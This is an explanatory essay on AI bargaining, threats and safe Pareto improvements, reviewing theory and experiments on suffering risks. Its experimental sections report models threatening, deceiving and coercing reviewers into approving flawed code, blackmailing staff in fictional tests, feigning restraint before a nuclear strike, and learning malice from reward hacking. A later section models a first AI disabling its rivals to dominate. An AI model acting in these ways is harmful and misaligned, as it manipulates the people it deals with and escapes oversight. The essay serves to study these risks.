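If all players do this, each gets at least as much as in its least favourite efficient outcome. In a dispute over a resource, nobody then ends up worse off than if it had given the other side everything. For example, suppose two AIs each demand 60 units out of 100 and would both lose 100 in a conflict. Each will accept any fallback that leaves the other with nothing. The only fallback that both accept may therefore be for neither to take any of the resource. This wastes the resource but is much better for both than losing 100.

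The guarantee doesn't protect Bob when Alice presses the button that destroys all his money, because ending up with nothing is no worse for him than handing all of it over. But a threat to create suffering can leave a target far worse off than losing everything it owns. Suppose a target has 100 units, refuses to pay 10, and minds the resulting suffering as much as a loss of 1,000. It ends up at −900, while giving up all its resources would have left it at zero. The guarantee rules out the suffering, though in the worst case the target forfeits all its resources. The threatener doesn't have to gain anything from this, so it has no more reason than before to make the threat.

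DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that the guarantee can't be stronger without further assumptions, because players can always have beliefs that lead them to stop at this minimum. If Alice were also willing to accept outcomes that were better for Bob, he might hold out for those and refuse the ones she liked best.

### The beliefs that this requires

An SPI leaves everyone at least as well off once all agents have adopted it, but each must also expect to benefit from adopting it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that every player will be at least as willing to use their renegotiation programs as any alternative if it holds two beliefs with certainty:

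- Programs that don't renegotiate will treat a renegotiation program exactly as they would have treated its default.
- If a player adds only the safe outcomes to its set, the others won't withdraw any of their own offers in response.

A further assumption is that a player who would do equally well either way chooses to renegotiate. The beliefs are plausible because no one seems to gain by punishing a player for being willing to renegotiate. The safe outcomes never give the other side more than it could have had by conceding.

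Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who commented on the work, found a weakness in this argument. The program in the paper offers its fallback to any opponent that uses the same kind of program, however aggressively that opponent bargains, so an opponent can bargain harder because it has little to lose if bargaining fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this should be easy to fix by offering the fallback only to agents that don't bargain harder against SPI users, but nobody has confirmed that the formal result still holds with this change.

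Other objections concern what agents know about each other. An agent that avoids reacting to detailed information, as in a commitment race, might look only at whether the other side uses SPIs, and then treat all SPI users more harshly. The theorem also assumes that agents commit independently. According to the Center, unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't need this assumption, but its researchers still have to check. Finally, agents have to verify how a program would have responded to commitments that nobody made. This is straightforward when the programs are short and open to inspection, but no one knows how to do it for a large neural network.

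*Research*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's overview of its recent work, lists signalling aggressiveness as another reason an agent might opt out. For example, a driver in Chicken who refuses to have the cars padded may look more willing to crash.

### Higher demands once conflict is cheaper

An SPI guarantees an improvement on the agents' original strategies, but agents may choose more aggressive strategies if they expect an SPI to limit the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. For example, someone with theft insurance may be less careful about locking the door.

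The whole benefit of an SPI could disappear if it leads AIs to make higher demands more often. In the earlier game, where two AIs could each demand 60, both did so about 1.6% of the time in equilibrium, and each lost 100 when they did. If an SPI replaces that loss with a payoff of zero, demanding 60 makes sense as long as the chance that the other AI does the same is below one third, up from 12.5%. In the new equilibrium, each AI demands 60 one third of the time, and both do so 11% of the time. Each AI still gets 40 on average, so neither gains from the SPI.

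Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might accept this, because the extra collisions are harmless as long as both AIs use the SPI. But if an AI that now demands 60 one time in three meets one that doesn't use SPIs and still demands 60 one time in eight, they will end up in a real conflict 4.2% of the time instead of 1.6%.

The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that could prevent this, although it isn't yet confident about how to define them:

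- **Participation independence.** The agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other agent hadn't taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence.** The agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known in advance that the other agent wouldn't take part.

An agent can satisfy participation independence and still violate foreknowledge independence. Suppose it demands 60% whether or not the other agent takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the other agent wouldn't. This violates foreknowledge independence because the agent raised its demand in the expectation of having an SPI to fall back on. The AIs that raise their demands in the example do the same.

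Under participation independence, joining an SPI can't lead the other side to demand more, so an agent's bargaining position is no worse than if it had stayed out. In the setting that DiGiovanni and colleagues study, this condition and the beliefs about punishment are enough to make joining worthwhile. Renegotiation programs satisfy the condition automatically, because players choose their defaults independently and the programs keep the demands in those defaults.

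The case for foreknowledge independence is less settled, but the Center notes one clear advantage. If an AI with an SPI makes the same demands it would have made without one, giving it the SPI doesn't make conflict more likely with AIs that don't use SPIs. The calculation above suggests that this matters a good deal while few agents use SPIs. But foreknowledge independence is the harder condition to check, because it depends on what an agent would have done with different expectations, possibly years earlier.

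### The gap in the justification

Oesterheld has raised a more basic problem, which the Center on Long-Term Risk calls the justification gap. In the Demand Game, the proof shows that the SPI's instructions are better than the default of telling the commissions to do their best, but not that they are better than the parliaments' other choices. For example, if Aliceland expects Bobbesia's commission to give way to a firm enough commitment, it could order its own commission to invade no matter what and expect to get 2.

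The proof compares each original strategy p only with its own improved version, f(p). An agent that could commit to some other strategy q therefore needs a further reason to choose f(p).

One response is to find an improvement that works for every strategy an agent might consider, including q. Renegotiation programs are an attempt to do this. If Aliceland wants to commit to invading, it can make that commitment its default and add a fallback in case Bobbesia has made the same commitment. As long as Aliceland holds the beliefs about punishment, it then has no reason to choose q over f(q). This solves much of the problem, but the solution depends entirely on those beliefs.

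Another response, which Oesterheld stresses, is for an agent to adopt a surrogate goal before deciding on its other commitments, so that the new goal guides them. Foreknowledge independence suggests the same order.

### Commitments that rule SPIs out

If the order of commitments matters, people or early AI systems could make SPIs impossible before anyone tries to use them. An AI acting hastily might bind its successors to a demand and a particular punishment for refusal, without letting them accept a substitute. It might also raise its demands in a way that makes others unwilling to join an SPI with it later.

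In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, developers try to keep an AI aligned by forbidding it to change its values without human approval. A war between AIs then wipes out humanity, leaving nobody to approve a surrogate goal, so the AI can never adopt one. The developers could have avoided this by making an exception for surrogate goals when the AI had no way of consulting humans. A misaligned AI might exploit such an exception by describing some other change to its values as a surrogate goal, but the Center considers that risk minimal.

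In its 2026 agenda, the Center plans to collect scenarios of this kind and turn them into a checklist that people and AI systems could consult before making commitments. It also wants to persuade technical staff at AI companies to keep open the option of using SPIs where this takes little effort. It will point to historical precedents such as single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies, and "counting coup", a custom among Native Americans of the Great Plains in which a warrior won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. The Center accepts that the checklist might be of little use, for instance if most of the danger comes from commitment races.

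The agenda also includes testing whether current AI models recognise and reason well about SPIs, and preparing to hand some of the theoretical work to AI research assistants. Handing over this work is difficult partly because people can't quickly check whether a conceptual argument is correct. The Center is less worried about a misaligned assistant sabotaging this research than it might be in other areas, because SPIs are supposed to benefit misaligned AIs too.

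One reader of the agenda, who had moved on to other research after failing to find good ways to make progress on SPIs, reasonably asked for a list of concrete scenarios in which SPIs should help. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni uses "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from algorithmic trading and lawsuits to talks between national AGI projects and negotiations over how to settle space. But the worked examples of SPIs are mostly small games, and they don't show what a company should build.

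### What SPIs would do about suffering

SPIs improve outcomes by the standards of the agents that use them, and those agents may not care about suffering. But if a target disvalues suffering and the threatener would lose something by creating it, such as the resources needed to run minds in misery, both prefer a fallback without suffering. An SPI could therefore prevent the kind of executed threats that make agential s-risks so worrying, even if the target refuses just as often as before.

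If neither side cares about suffering, an SPI may not reduce it. Two paperclip maximisers might agree to simulate a war instead of fighting one, and the simulated soldiers might be able to feel. The maximisers could run the simulation many times to get a reliable answer. Both would be better off, but there might be more suffering than in a real war. Someone who cared about this would have to insist on a method that didn't involve sentient minds, such as a lottery based on estimates that both sides accept.

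SPIs help less when the threatener is spiteful. Even a mildly spiteful threatener may prefer carrying out the threat to a fallback in which nothing happens, and it would then reject the fallback. If the threatener is purely spiteful, no Pareto improvement exists. A sadist that wants suffering for its own sake would also reject most fallbacks that removed the suffering.

Like a surrogate goal, an SPI does not prevent extortion. The guarantee that a target ends up no worse off than if it had given in completely is less reassuring if the threatener would use the resources it gained to run digital workers that suffer. But in that case the target would have counted this suffering as part of the harm of giving in.

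### Whether agents would adopt SPIs anyway

If SPIs benefit everyone, advanced AI systems might discover and use them without help. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks they probably will, but considers this "arguably not overwhelmingly likely". AI systems could become very capable in general without learning to think carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining, and they or their developers might rule SPIs out by mistake. Even if nobody rules SPIs out, agents might not adopt them before the first serious conflicts.

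There is good reason to expect agents to adopt safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), because they can do so without agreeing on what is fair or giving up any bargaining power. An agent that offers to renegotiate loses nothing against agents that ignore the offer, as long as they don't punish it for offering, whereas rejecting unfair demands works well only if many others respond to that policy. But an SPI that relies on renegotiation works only if both sides have adopted it. If agents met at random, 64% of pairs would be protected if 80% of agents had adopted compatible versions, but only 9% if 30% had. Surrogate goals have the advantage that a single target can adopt one, although threateners still have to notice the goal and believe it is real.

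Outside effort therefore seems most useful early, when few agents can verify each other's commitments and a mistake could bind their successors. The case for keeping SPIs possible is stronger than for installing them in AI systems now. Keeping them possible may require only a few exceptions in rules that developers would write anyway, while an SPI installed too soon might raise an AI's demands in conflicts with agents that don't share it.

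## How present AI systems bargain and threaten

Language models already bargain, bluff and threaten when researchers put them in situations that call for it. These experiments are weak evidence about the behavior of far more capable agents, but they bear on some of the theory's assumptions, such as whether agents give in to threats and whether developers can get an AI to treat a harmless threat like a real one.

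The earliest relevant work used much simpler agents. In 2021, Stastny and colleagues studied trained agents with incompatible norms of fairness. This was a small-scale version of Kokotajlo's scenario, in which two AGIs use different bargaining solutions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report, cites their work to support the point that several rational strategies can be incompatible with one another.

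The Foundation's report also describes two tests of language models from 2024. Piatti and colleagues had 15 models manage shared fishing grounds, pastures and pollution, and even the most advanced model prevented the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Rivera and colleagues put AI agents in charge of eight nations, and all five models tested escalated conflicts, even from a neutral start. Neither result is evidence of extortion, because a model that overfishes harms the others as a by-product, and a nation can build up weapons without demanding anything.

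The report predicts that an AI system might extort people by threatening to release private information gathered through surveillance, or hack another AI system to limit its resources. If AI improves at attacking computer systems faster than at defending them, such threats could become easier to make, more common and perhaps harder to detect. The report recommends designing AI systems that don't use these tactics and aren't susceptible to them.

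### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions but were free to act differently. The Center on Long-Term Risk has named the simulation, Project Kahn, as a possible setting for its own tests of how models bargain.

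No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when losing badly. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. After a nuclear-level action, which could be anything from raising the alert level to launching an attack, the opponent de-escalated 25% of the time. To know whether such actions helped or backfired, one would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary moves.

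At least one side made nuclear signals in every game, so never giving in did not protect these models from threats. The rules explain much of this. Each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, although both sides also lost forces in the fighting. A model could therefore gain ground by escalating even if its opponent wasn't intimidated, like a threatener that profits from carrying out its threat. A model that conceded lost territory and had no way to get a binding promise in return. The models also couldn't prove in advance that they would refuse to give in.

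Some of the models' announcements were threats in the strict sense, demands backed by harm to something the target was supposed to value. In a contest over resources, Gemini told GPT-5.2 to cease all operations or face a full nuclear launch against its population centres. Gemini didn't follow through. None of the tournament's three all-out nuclear wars happened in that scenario, and GPT-5.2 won both of its resource games that had a deadline.

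Much of the aggression came without a prior threat. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. That may be good tactics, but an unexpected attack can't extract a concession, because a threat has to reach the target before the target decides. The simulation also made threats hard to use, because a model saw its opponent's announcement only on the following turn, together with what the opponent had done in the meantime.

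Payne reports that deterrence succeeded only a few times, and for models that had already shown they would follow through. This fits Armstrong's point that carrying out one threat can make later ones more effective. Payne also concludes that opponents who found each other credible could escalate faster instead of holding back, citing games in which a model played against itself.

| Players | How credible they found each other | First nuclear-level action | Length of game |
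|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini and Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

Each pair played only one game, so this is weak evidence. The two copies of GPT-5.2 trusted each other's signals as much as the two copies of Claude did, and the GPT-5.2 game ran to the turn limit without going beyond nuclear signalling. What opponents expected a model to do seems to have mattered more than whether they found its signals credible. Opponents expected GPT-5.2 to show restraint, so they were not deterred from escalating against it.

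GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of its eight games with one. In one game with a deadline, it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint and then chose a large nuclear strike on turn 19. A player that is about to lose risks little by doing something drastic, and if the game is about to end, a damaged reputation won't hurt it later. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of the scenarios could have contributed. Even so, a model that seems restrained in one test may not be restrained in another.

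Payne included random accidents, which critics consider a serious flaw. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that the simulation would replace it with one that was one to three steps more aggressive. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay responding to the study, points out that accidents never made an action milder. The 21 games had 46 accidents, and two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened because accidents escalated more limited actions chosen by GPT-5.2. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The accidents don't explain why no model conceded, but they make the totals for extreme actions a poor measure of what the models chose.

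The instructions probably influenced the models too. The briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, cunning and prone to dramatic gestures, and Claude used similar language when it played that leader. The briefing may also partly explain why Gemini often described its unpredictability as a strategic tool, much like Ellsberg's threatener who gains by appearing irrational. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever side it played, which suggests that the briefing doesn't fully explain their behavior.

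Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest another reason for the escalation. Models learn about nuclear strategy from published writing, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts seldom reach the training data. Panda and Reddie admit they can't confirm this. Their explanation also doesn't account for why GPT-5.2, which presumably read much of the same material, was so passive without a deadline.

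### Models instructed to coerce

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests coercion more directly. In three of its five settings, one AI agent asks another, the reviewer, to approve something that breaks the rules, such as computer code with a security flaw. The experimenters tell the first agent to get approval by persuasion, deception or coercion, and compare the results with runs in which it simply makes the request. For coercion, they also give it tools for putting pressure on the reviewer. Some disrupt the reviewer's work, while others expose a named (fictional) person to financial or reputational harm. The reviewer sees the effects in system alerts, so it has reason to take further threats seriously.

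The table shows the average increase in the approval rate, in percentage points.

| Method | All runs with the instruction | Runs in which the agent tried the method and broke no other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 31.2 | 35.5 |
| Persuasion | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Coercion | 5.7 | 15.0 |

Coercion was the least effective method and the hardest to get models to use. The 15-point figure is probably too high, because the runs in which an agent chose to coerce may have differed in other ways. An analysis by Smith and colleagues suggests that attempting coercion raised approval by only about 6 points. Even the smaller figures may partly reflect persistence, since an agent given the instruction could keep trying after a rejection, whereas the comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision.

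If threats win a concession only 6% of the time, few threateners can profit from them. By the same calculation as for Alice's button, a threatener that always followed through would profit only if its loss from carrying out a threat was less than about 6% of what it demanded. For an AI agent that can cause trouble by calling a software tool, the loss might well be that small.

These were threats in the defined sense whenever the agent made the harm conditional on a refusal, and most of the models that used coercion made explicit threats. Some threatened to harm the named person instead of the reviewer. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the danger that concerns s-risk researchers, because such a threat can work only if the target cares what happens to someone else. However, the reviewers never cited the threats as their reason for approving a request. The threats may not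 have influenced them, or they may have given in and justified the decision another way.

In a fourth setting, the agents negotiated a meeting time on behalf of two users. Coercion sometimes won the agent's preferred slot, but more negotiations ended without a deal, which cancelled out most of the gain. Deception didn't have this drawback, so an agent that can get what it wants by lying may have little use for threats, at least while its targets are easy to fool.

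### Blackmail and malicious characters

When an agent makes a threat because someone told it to, this shows that it can make threats, but not whether it is inclined to. Lynch and colleagues and the AI company Anthropic published tests in 2025 that are more informative about inclination. Smith and colleagues note that leading models in these fictional scenarios resorted to blackmailing members of staff. This is extortion in the defined sense, but the target was a person, the threatened harm was the release of information, and no real person was at risk.

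A model that blackmails someone to get its way does not necessarily want them to suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's experimental work focuses on a separate question, whether models can acquire a malicious or spiteful character. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes research on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads it to act maliciously in unrelated situations. The Center helped with the original study, and its later work found that the same thing can happen when the training examples show only reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in a task's grading. In one case study, the effect appeared even though the training data contained no misbehaviour.

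The Center on Long-Term Risk also led work on a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. During training, researchers openly request the bad behaviour in the prompt, so the model is less likely to learn it as part of its general character. Anthropic found that this helped prevent both reward hacking and the broader misalignment that follows from it.

These results make it more plausible that a developer could produce a malicious model without intending to. They don't show that such a model would be spiteful enough to accept losses to hurt an opponent. A model that has learned to talk like a villain may say cruel things without being willing to accept losses to do them. The Center has tested whether training on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss, makes models spiteful, but it had not published the results by the time of its review.

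Tests of single models may also miss behavior that emerges when models interact. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* points out that models in a long exchange can push each other into situations very unlike those in their safety training. A model that wouldn't normally threaten anyone might start to do so after a hundred messages from an aggressive opponent.

### Teaching a model to mind a harmless threat

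Surrogate goals have been tested more directly than the other proposed remedies. Oesterheld and colleagues tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an equally serious threat against the person they represent. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with both kinds of threat, and tried four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained the surrogate goal and asked the model to adopt it. Another was fine-tuning, or further training, on examples that used the model's own response to the threat against the person as the correct response to the threat to burn money.

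The third method split the task into steps, using a separate conversation with the model for each:

1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the scenario with the corresponding real threat, such as negative advertisements instead of burnt money.
3. The model reads only the rewritten scenario and decides whether to give in.

The fourth method was the same, except that the researchers first trained a model to do the rewriting.

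Using separate conversations for the three steps helps with Kovařík's objection that a target will resist more once it knows a threat is harmless. In the third step, the model cannot know that the threat is harmless, so if the first two steps go well, it is as likely to give in as it would be to the real threat. A model that went through all three steps in one conversation might be less willing to give in, because it would remember that nobody was going to get hurt.

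Fine-tuning and the three-step method worked about equally well, and both did much better than the simple prompt. The researchers also tested for side effects: whether the model would take pointless threats seriously, try to stop people from burning money when nobody had made a threat, or do worse on standard tests of ability and behaviour. The step-by-step methods did best on these tests, since a model that detects no surrogate threat responds as usual. Fine-tuning and the simple prompt caused strong unwanted effects in some cases.

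All the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model when the results appeared in April 2026, so newer models might do better with a prompt alone. More importantly, the scenarios tested only the target, with no live threatener to convince. The three-step method may make convincing a threatener easier, because an outsider could read the instructions more easily than the goals inside a neural network. The target would still have to prove that it was following them.

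There is much less evidence on safe Pareto improvements in general. The Center on Long-Term Risk says it has "anecdotally" found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the concept, even with plenty of background material, though they help with some tasks. This is a few specialists' impression, and their April 2026 agenda gives a preliminary example but no measured failure rates.

The planned tests would check whether a model recommends an irreversible commitment that rules out SPIs, misunderstands what an SPI is, refuses to use one because it is confused about the other side's incentives, or is too confident about questions on which experts disagree. The Center intends to start with ordinary conversations, move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and eventually use richer settings such as Project Kahn and Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy.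 It expects that clear-cut failures may occur in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and it isn't sure how much they would reveal about future systems.

A separate benchmark would measure how well models can do research on SPIs, for instance by asking them to find errors in theoretical claims or reproduce the Center's unpublished results. The Center plans to keep this benchmark private for now, because AI companies could otherwise use it to train models in general conceptual reasoning.

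### Goals, commitments and the power to harm

The agents in these experiments got their goals from a prompt. Payne's national leaders existed for at most 40 turns, and the agents that asked for approval had four messages each. An agent with such a short future has little reason to care about its reputation, and even less to bind its successors. It also loses nothing of its own if a threat goes wrong, so a model's readiness to choose nuclear war in a game is a poor guide to what an agent with lasting goals would risk.

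The agents also couldn't make the binding commitments that the theory requires, and without these there can be no commitment race. Payne's models could announce one thing and do another, and the coercive agents could back down at any time. Researchers could fairly easily add binding commitments to a simulation by letting each model submit an instruction that the software carries out whatever happens.

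The harm was also fictional or minor, and no agent could create minds that suffer. This may matter little for studying how agents choose threats, because a model can respond to a described harm as if it were real. A more important limitation is that no threatener in these studies faced targets that differed only in what they cared about. Researchers could tell a threatener that one target wants money and another wants to prevent suffering, let it choose from several threats that would take equal resources to carry out, and see whether it threatens the second target with suffering. If it did, that would support the first step of the argument about s-risks, but not the claim that an agent would carry out the threat when doing so actually left it worse off.

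## How much suffering researchers expect from threats

Researchers disagree widely about how much suffering to expect from threats, and few give numbers. The Center on Long-Term Risk has taken the danger most seriously. In the research agenda it began publishing in December 2019, it said that threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI agents or by people with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. It noted that strategic threats had endangered civilisation before, as in the Cold War, and thought advanced AI could make their consequences much worse.

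An unlikely event can still be one of the largest sources of expected suffering. The Cold War supports only part of the claim, because it shows that powerful rivals make terrible threats, but neither side carried out its threat of nuclear attack.

### Forethought's worry about good futures

In their Forethought essay, Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill ask whether the future could come close to the best one possible. They think the most promising route is trade between groups with different values, though threats could undermine this.

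Forethought gives an example in which executed threats take up 1% of all resources and do as much damage as possible. If harms and goods weigh equally, the future loses only 2% of its value, half because those resources do no good and half because they do harm. If harms weigh 100 times as much as goods, the future contains 100 points of harm and 99 points of good, which makes it slightly worse than nothing.

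The damage also depends on how goods and bads add up. The table gives Forethought's conclusions, assuming that a small but meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats.

| View of value | Chance of a nearly best future |
|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit, goods and bads count together, and bads don't weigh heavily | Likely |
| The same, but bads weigh heavily | Unlikely |
| Value has an upper limit, and goods and bads count separately | Unlikely |
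| Value has no upper limit, and bads don't weigh heavily | Uncertain at best |
| Value has no upper limit, and bads weigh heavily | Unlikely |

In the third row, a very large civilisation would probably produce enough good to reach the upper limit and enough bad to reach the lower one. The total then can't be positive if the lower limit is at least as far from zero as the upper one. If there is no lower limit, the total will probably be negative. In the fourth row, threats are only part of the problem. Groups that each want as many resources as possible for different purposes also have little to gain from trade.

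Since most of these views are sensitive to executed threats, Forethought concludes that people should try hard to prevent them, even if that means giving up other things of value. This follows if the figure of one percent of resources is right, but Forethought doesn't estimate how likely that is. Threateners don't have to carry out threats that succeed, so executed threats would use up that much only if bargaining failed on an enormous scale.

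Will MacAskill writes in his essay summary *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that threats might be quite hard to prevent. His best guess is that, if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5–10% of its potential value. His earlier estimate was below 1%, and he raised it partly because of the prospect of partial moral agreement combined with trade. But he says this prospect justifies a figure comfortably above 1% "at least when putting s-risks to the side", which he calls a big caveat. His figures therefore don't show how much value he expects threats to destroy.

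### Christiano's factor of 100

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known sceptical estimate in an online discussion of a talk on s-risks by Max Daniel. Another commenter had suggested that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than an existential risk, such as human extinction, without being a million times less likely, in which case everyone should work on s-risks. Christiano guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than existential risks, and that the available ways of reducing them directly were perhaps 10 times less effective.

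His factor of 100 therefore compares s-risks of every kind, not just threats, with existential risks. Together, his two guesses imply that s-risks deserve priority only if they are more than 1,000 times as bad as existential risks. Christiano agreed that a factor of a million would be enough, but he thought that figure came from a mistake about averages.

Christiano put the chance that good things can be produced as efficiently as bad ones above 25%. Suppose the chance is exactly 25%, and that an s-risk would create suffering as bad as losing a future worth V. If good things can be produced that efficiently, extinction would destroy a future worth V. Otherwise, it would destroy almost nothing of value. The average loss from extinction is then about V/4, so the suffering is about four times as bad. Someone who instead calculates how many times worse the suffering is in each case and averages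 those ratios can get a number in the millions, because the ratio is enormous when extinction destroys almost nothing of value.

People who put suffering first can reply, as Christiano anticipated, that even very efficient pleasure doesn't make up for agony. Most creatures want to go on living despite the possibility of extreme pain, and suffering-focused thinkers tend to dismiss this preference as a product of evolution. But evolution also produced the horror of pain, so Christiano saw no reason to trust that horror and dismiss the wish to live. The evolutionary argument alone therefore can't establish whether pleasure can make up for agony, but his response doesn't address other reasons for giving suffering extra weight.

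Christiano agreed with the Center on Long-Term Risk that the danger lies in conflict, the only specific scenario in the discussion that he thought might lead to optimised suffering. Shah later reached a similar view. Christiano's best idea for a direct remedy was to make civilisation less vulnerable to extortion. He considered this less urgent than alignment, because people who had succeeded at alignment could work on extortion afterwards, unless alignment failed and left civilisation committed to a mistaken theory of how to make decisions.

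His numbers were offhand guesses in a comment and don't deserve much weight. The argument about urgency deserves more, but it depends on how many harmful commitments people and AI systems make before anyone works out how to handle extortion.

### Whether capable agents will manage without help

Other sceptics expect capable agents to solve bargaining problems themselves, as Yudkowsky does in the dispute over commitment races. Forethought partly supports this view, arguing that superintelligent negotiators could work for their clients in enormous numbers, spend as long as they liked looking for deals that benefit everyone, and write contracts that nobody could break.

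In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 plan, DiGiovanni doesn't dispute that AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) without help, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify making this even more likely. This is a much weaker claim than that capable agents will usually fail to use SPIs, and evidence that they usually succeed wouldn't refute it.

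A 2026 post listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk calls it confused to assume that capable agents will reach an equilibrium, with each responding correctly to what the others do. Optimism about such agents often relies on this assumption. The post recommends asking what the agents believe about one another instead. Intelligence should improve those beliefs, but two very intelligent agents may know little about each other when they first make commitments.

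### What an estimate would need

An estimate of the suffering from threats can be broken into five parts:

expected suffering = P(A) × P(T | A) × N × e × H.

Here P(A) is the probability that several powerful agents exist and bargain over large stakes, and P(T | A) is the probability that, if they do, at least one potential target disvalues suffering. N is the average number of threats to create suffering in such a world, e is the share of those threats that agents carry out, and H is the average amount of suffering that an executed threat creates.

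| Part | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Several powerful agents | Theoretical models of how AIs might gain dominance | Reliable values to put into the models |
| A target that disvalues suffering | Many people care about the suffering of others | How much such people, or AIs acting for them, will control |
| A threat to create suffering | Human extortion, and threats by language models in experiments | Any case of an AI choosing this threat because of its target's values |
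| Execution | Wars, and models that follow through in simulations | A rate for agents with lasting goals of their own |
| Scale | Rough estimates of how many minds a star could support | Whether software can suffer, and how much of it a threatener would run |

The second part has the best support, since people who care about suffering already exist. *Value Leakage*, a 2026 paper listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk, adds a little evidence about AI systems. It found that language models' own values, including a preference for morally good outcomes, affect their answers to practical questions, usually without disclosure to the user. But a model gives up nothing by slanting an answer, whereas a target of extortion has to be willing to give something up.

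Forethought makes a rough guess that altruistic preferences will be about ten times as common among those competing for distant galaxies as among people in general. After a period of great wealth, many people may have satisfied their ordinary wants, so the competitors will be those who still want vastly more resources. If one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, about one competitor in 100 would. Altruists would then be worth extorting, but the less they control, the less a threatener can gain from them.

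The scale of the suffering is the least certain part of these estimates. Probabilities can't exceed one, but the amount of suffering could vary by many orders of magnitude, so two researchers who agreed on all the probabilities could still reach very different totals. The expected amount might come almost entirely from a few extreme, unlikely cases.

Guessing each part separately and multiplying the results would also be a mistake, because the same change can affect more than one of them. If targets commit themselves to refusing, N should fall but e should rise. If threateners become better at committing themselves to carrying out their threats, N may rise, and e may rise or fall.

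Some of the missing work may exist in private. Forethought observes that very little has been published on threats, partly because learning about them can make them more likely, so researchers hesitate to publish. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise keeps much of its research on when to intervene against s-risks private. Outsiders therefore have to judge the danger mostly from published arguments, without seeing any estimates the Center used to set its priorities.

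### One dominant AI or several

Threats need at least two parties, so P(A) depends on whether one AI system comes to dominate the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this in a draft paper. The first advanced AI wants to disable its rivals before they can stop it. It succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second AI's development is behind the first's. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, the second AI is ready on day 18 and survives. If an attack takes only 6 days and the lag is 60, the first AI wins before it has a rival.

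One AI will therefore dominate if attacks take less time to prepare than defences, or less time than the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that both conditions are fairly likely. Their evidence on attack and defence comes from cybersecurity, where an attacker with modest resources needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. With enough investment, the defender may find nearly all the flaws and gain the advantage. The model's assumptions are clear, but nobody knows what numbers to put into it.

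Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would nonetheless prefer several AIs to one. If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity, then a single ruling AI has only a 10% chance of being friendly. In a large population, about a tenth of the AIs would be aligned, and people may also gain influence by joining coalitions.

The same example looks worse when threats are considered. If the aligned AIs care about suffering and the others don't, a world with ten AIs has one likely target and nine possible threateners, which makes nine pairs. A world with a hundred AIs has ten likely targets and 90 possible threateners, which makes 900 pairs, while a world with one AI has none. Most pairs may never come into conflict, however, and a larger population also has more third parties that could punish extortion.

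Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise that people could become casualties of endless wars between AIs. They accept that if persistent conflict is likely enough, gambling on a single AI being aligned could be safer for humanity. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering might prefer that gamble even if conflict were less likely, because a conflict in which AIs carry out their threats could be worse than extinction.

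One dominant AI wouldn't remove every danger. Rivals could still threaten each other before one of them won, and an AI about to lose everything might not be deterred by what it would lose by carrying out a threat. A dominant AI controlled by a sadist could cause suffering without needing to bargain. Forethought also warns that when only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them holds the correct moral views. Preventing threats by concentrating power would therefore be very risky.

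### Whether obedient AI would prevent conflict

An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its overseers want. In a 2022 Center on Long-Term Risk series, Clifton and colleagues argue that intent alignment isn't enough to prevent conflicts the overseers wouldn't endorse.

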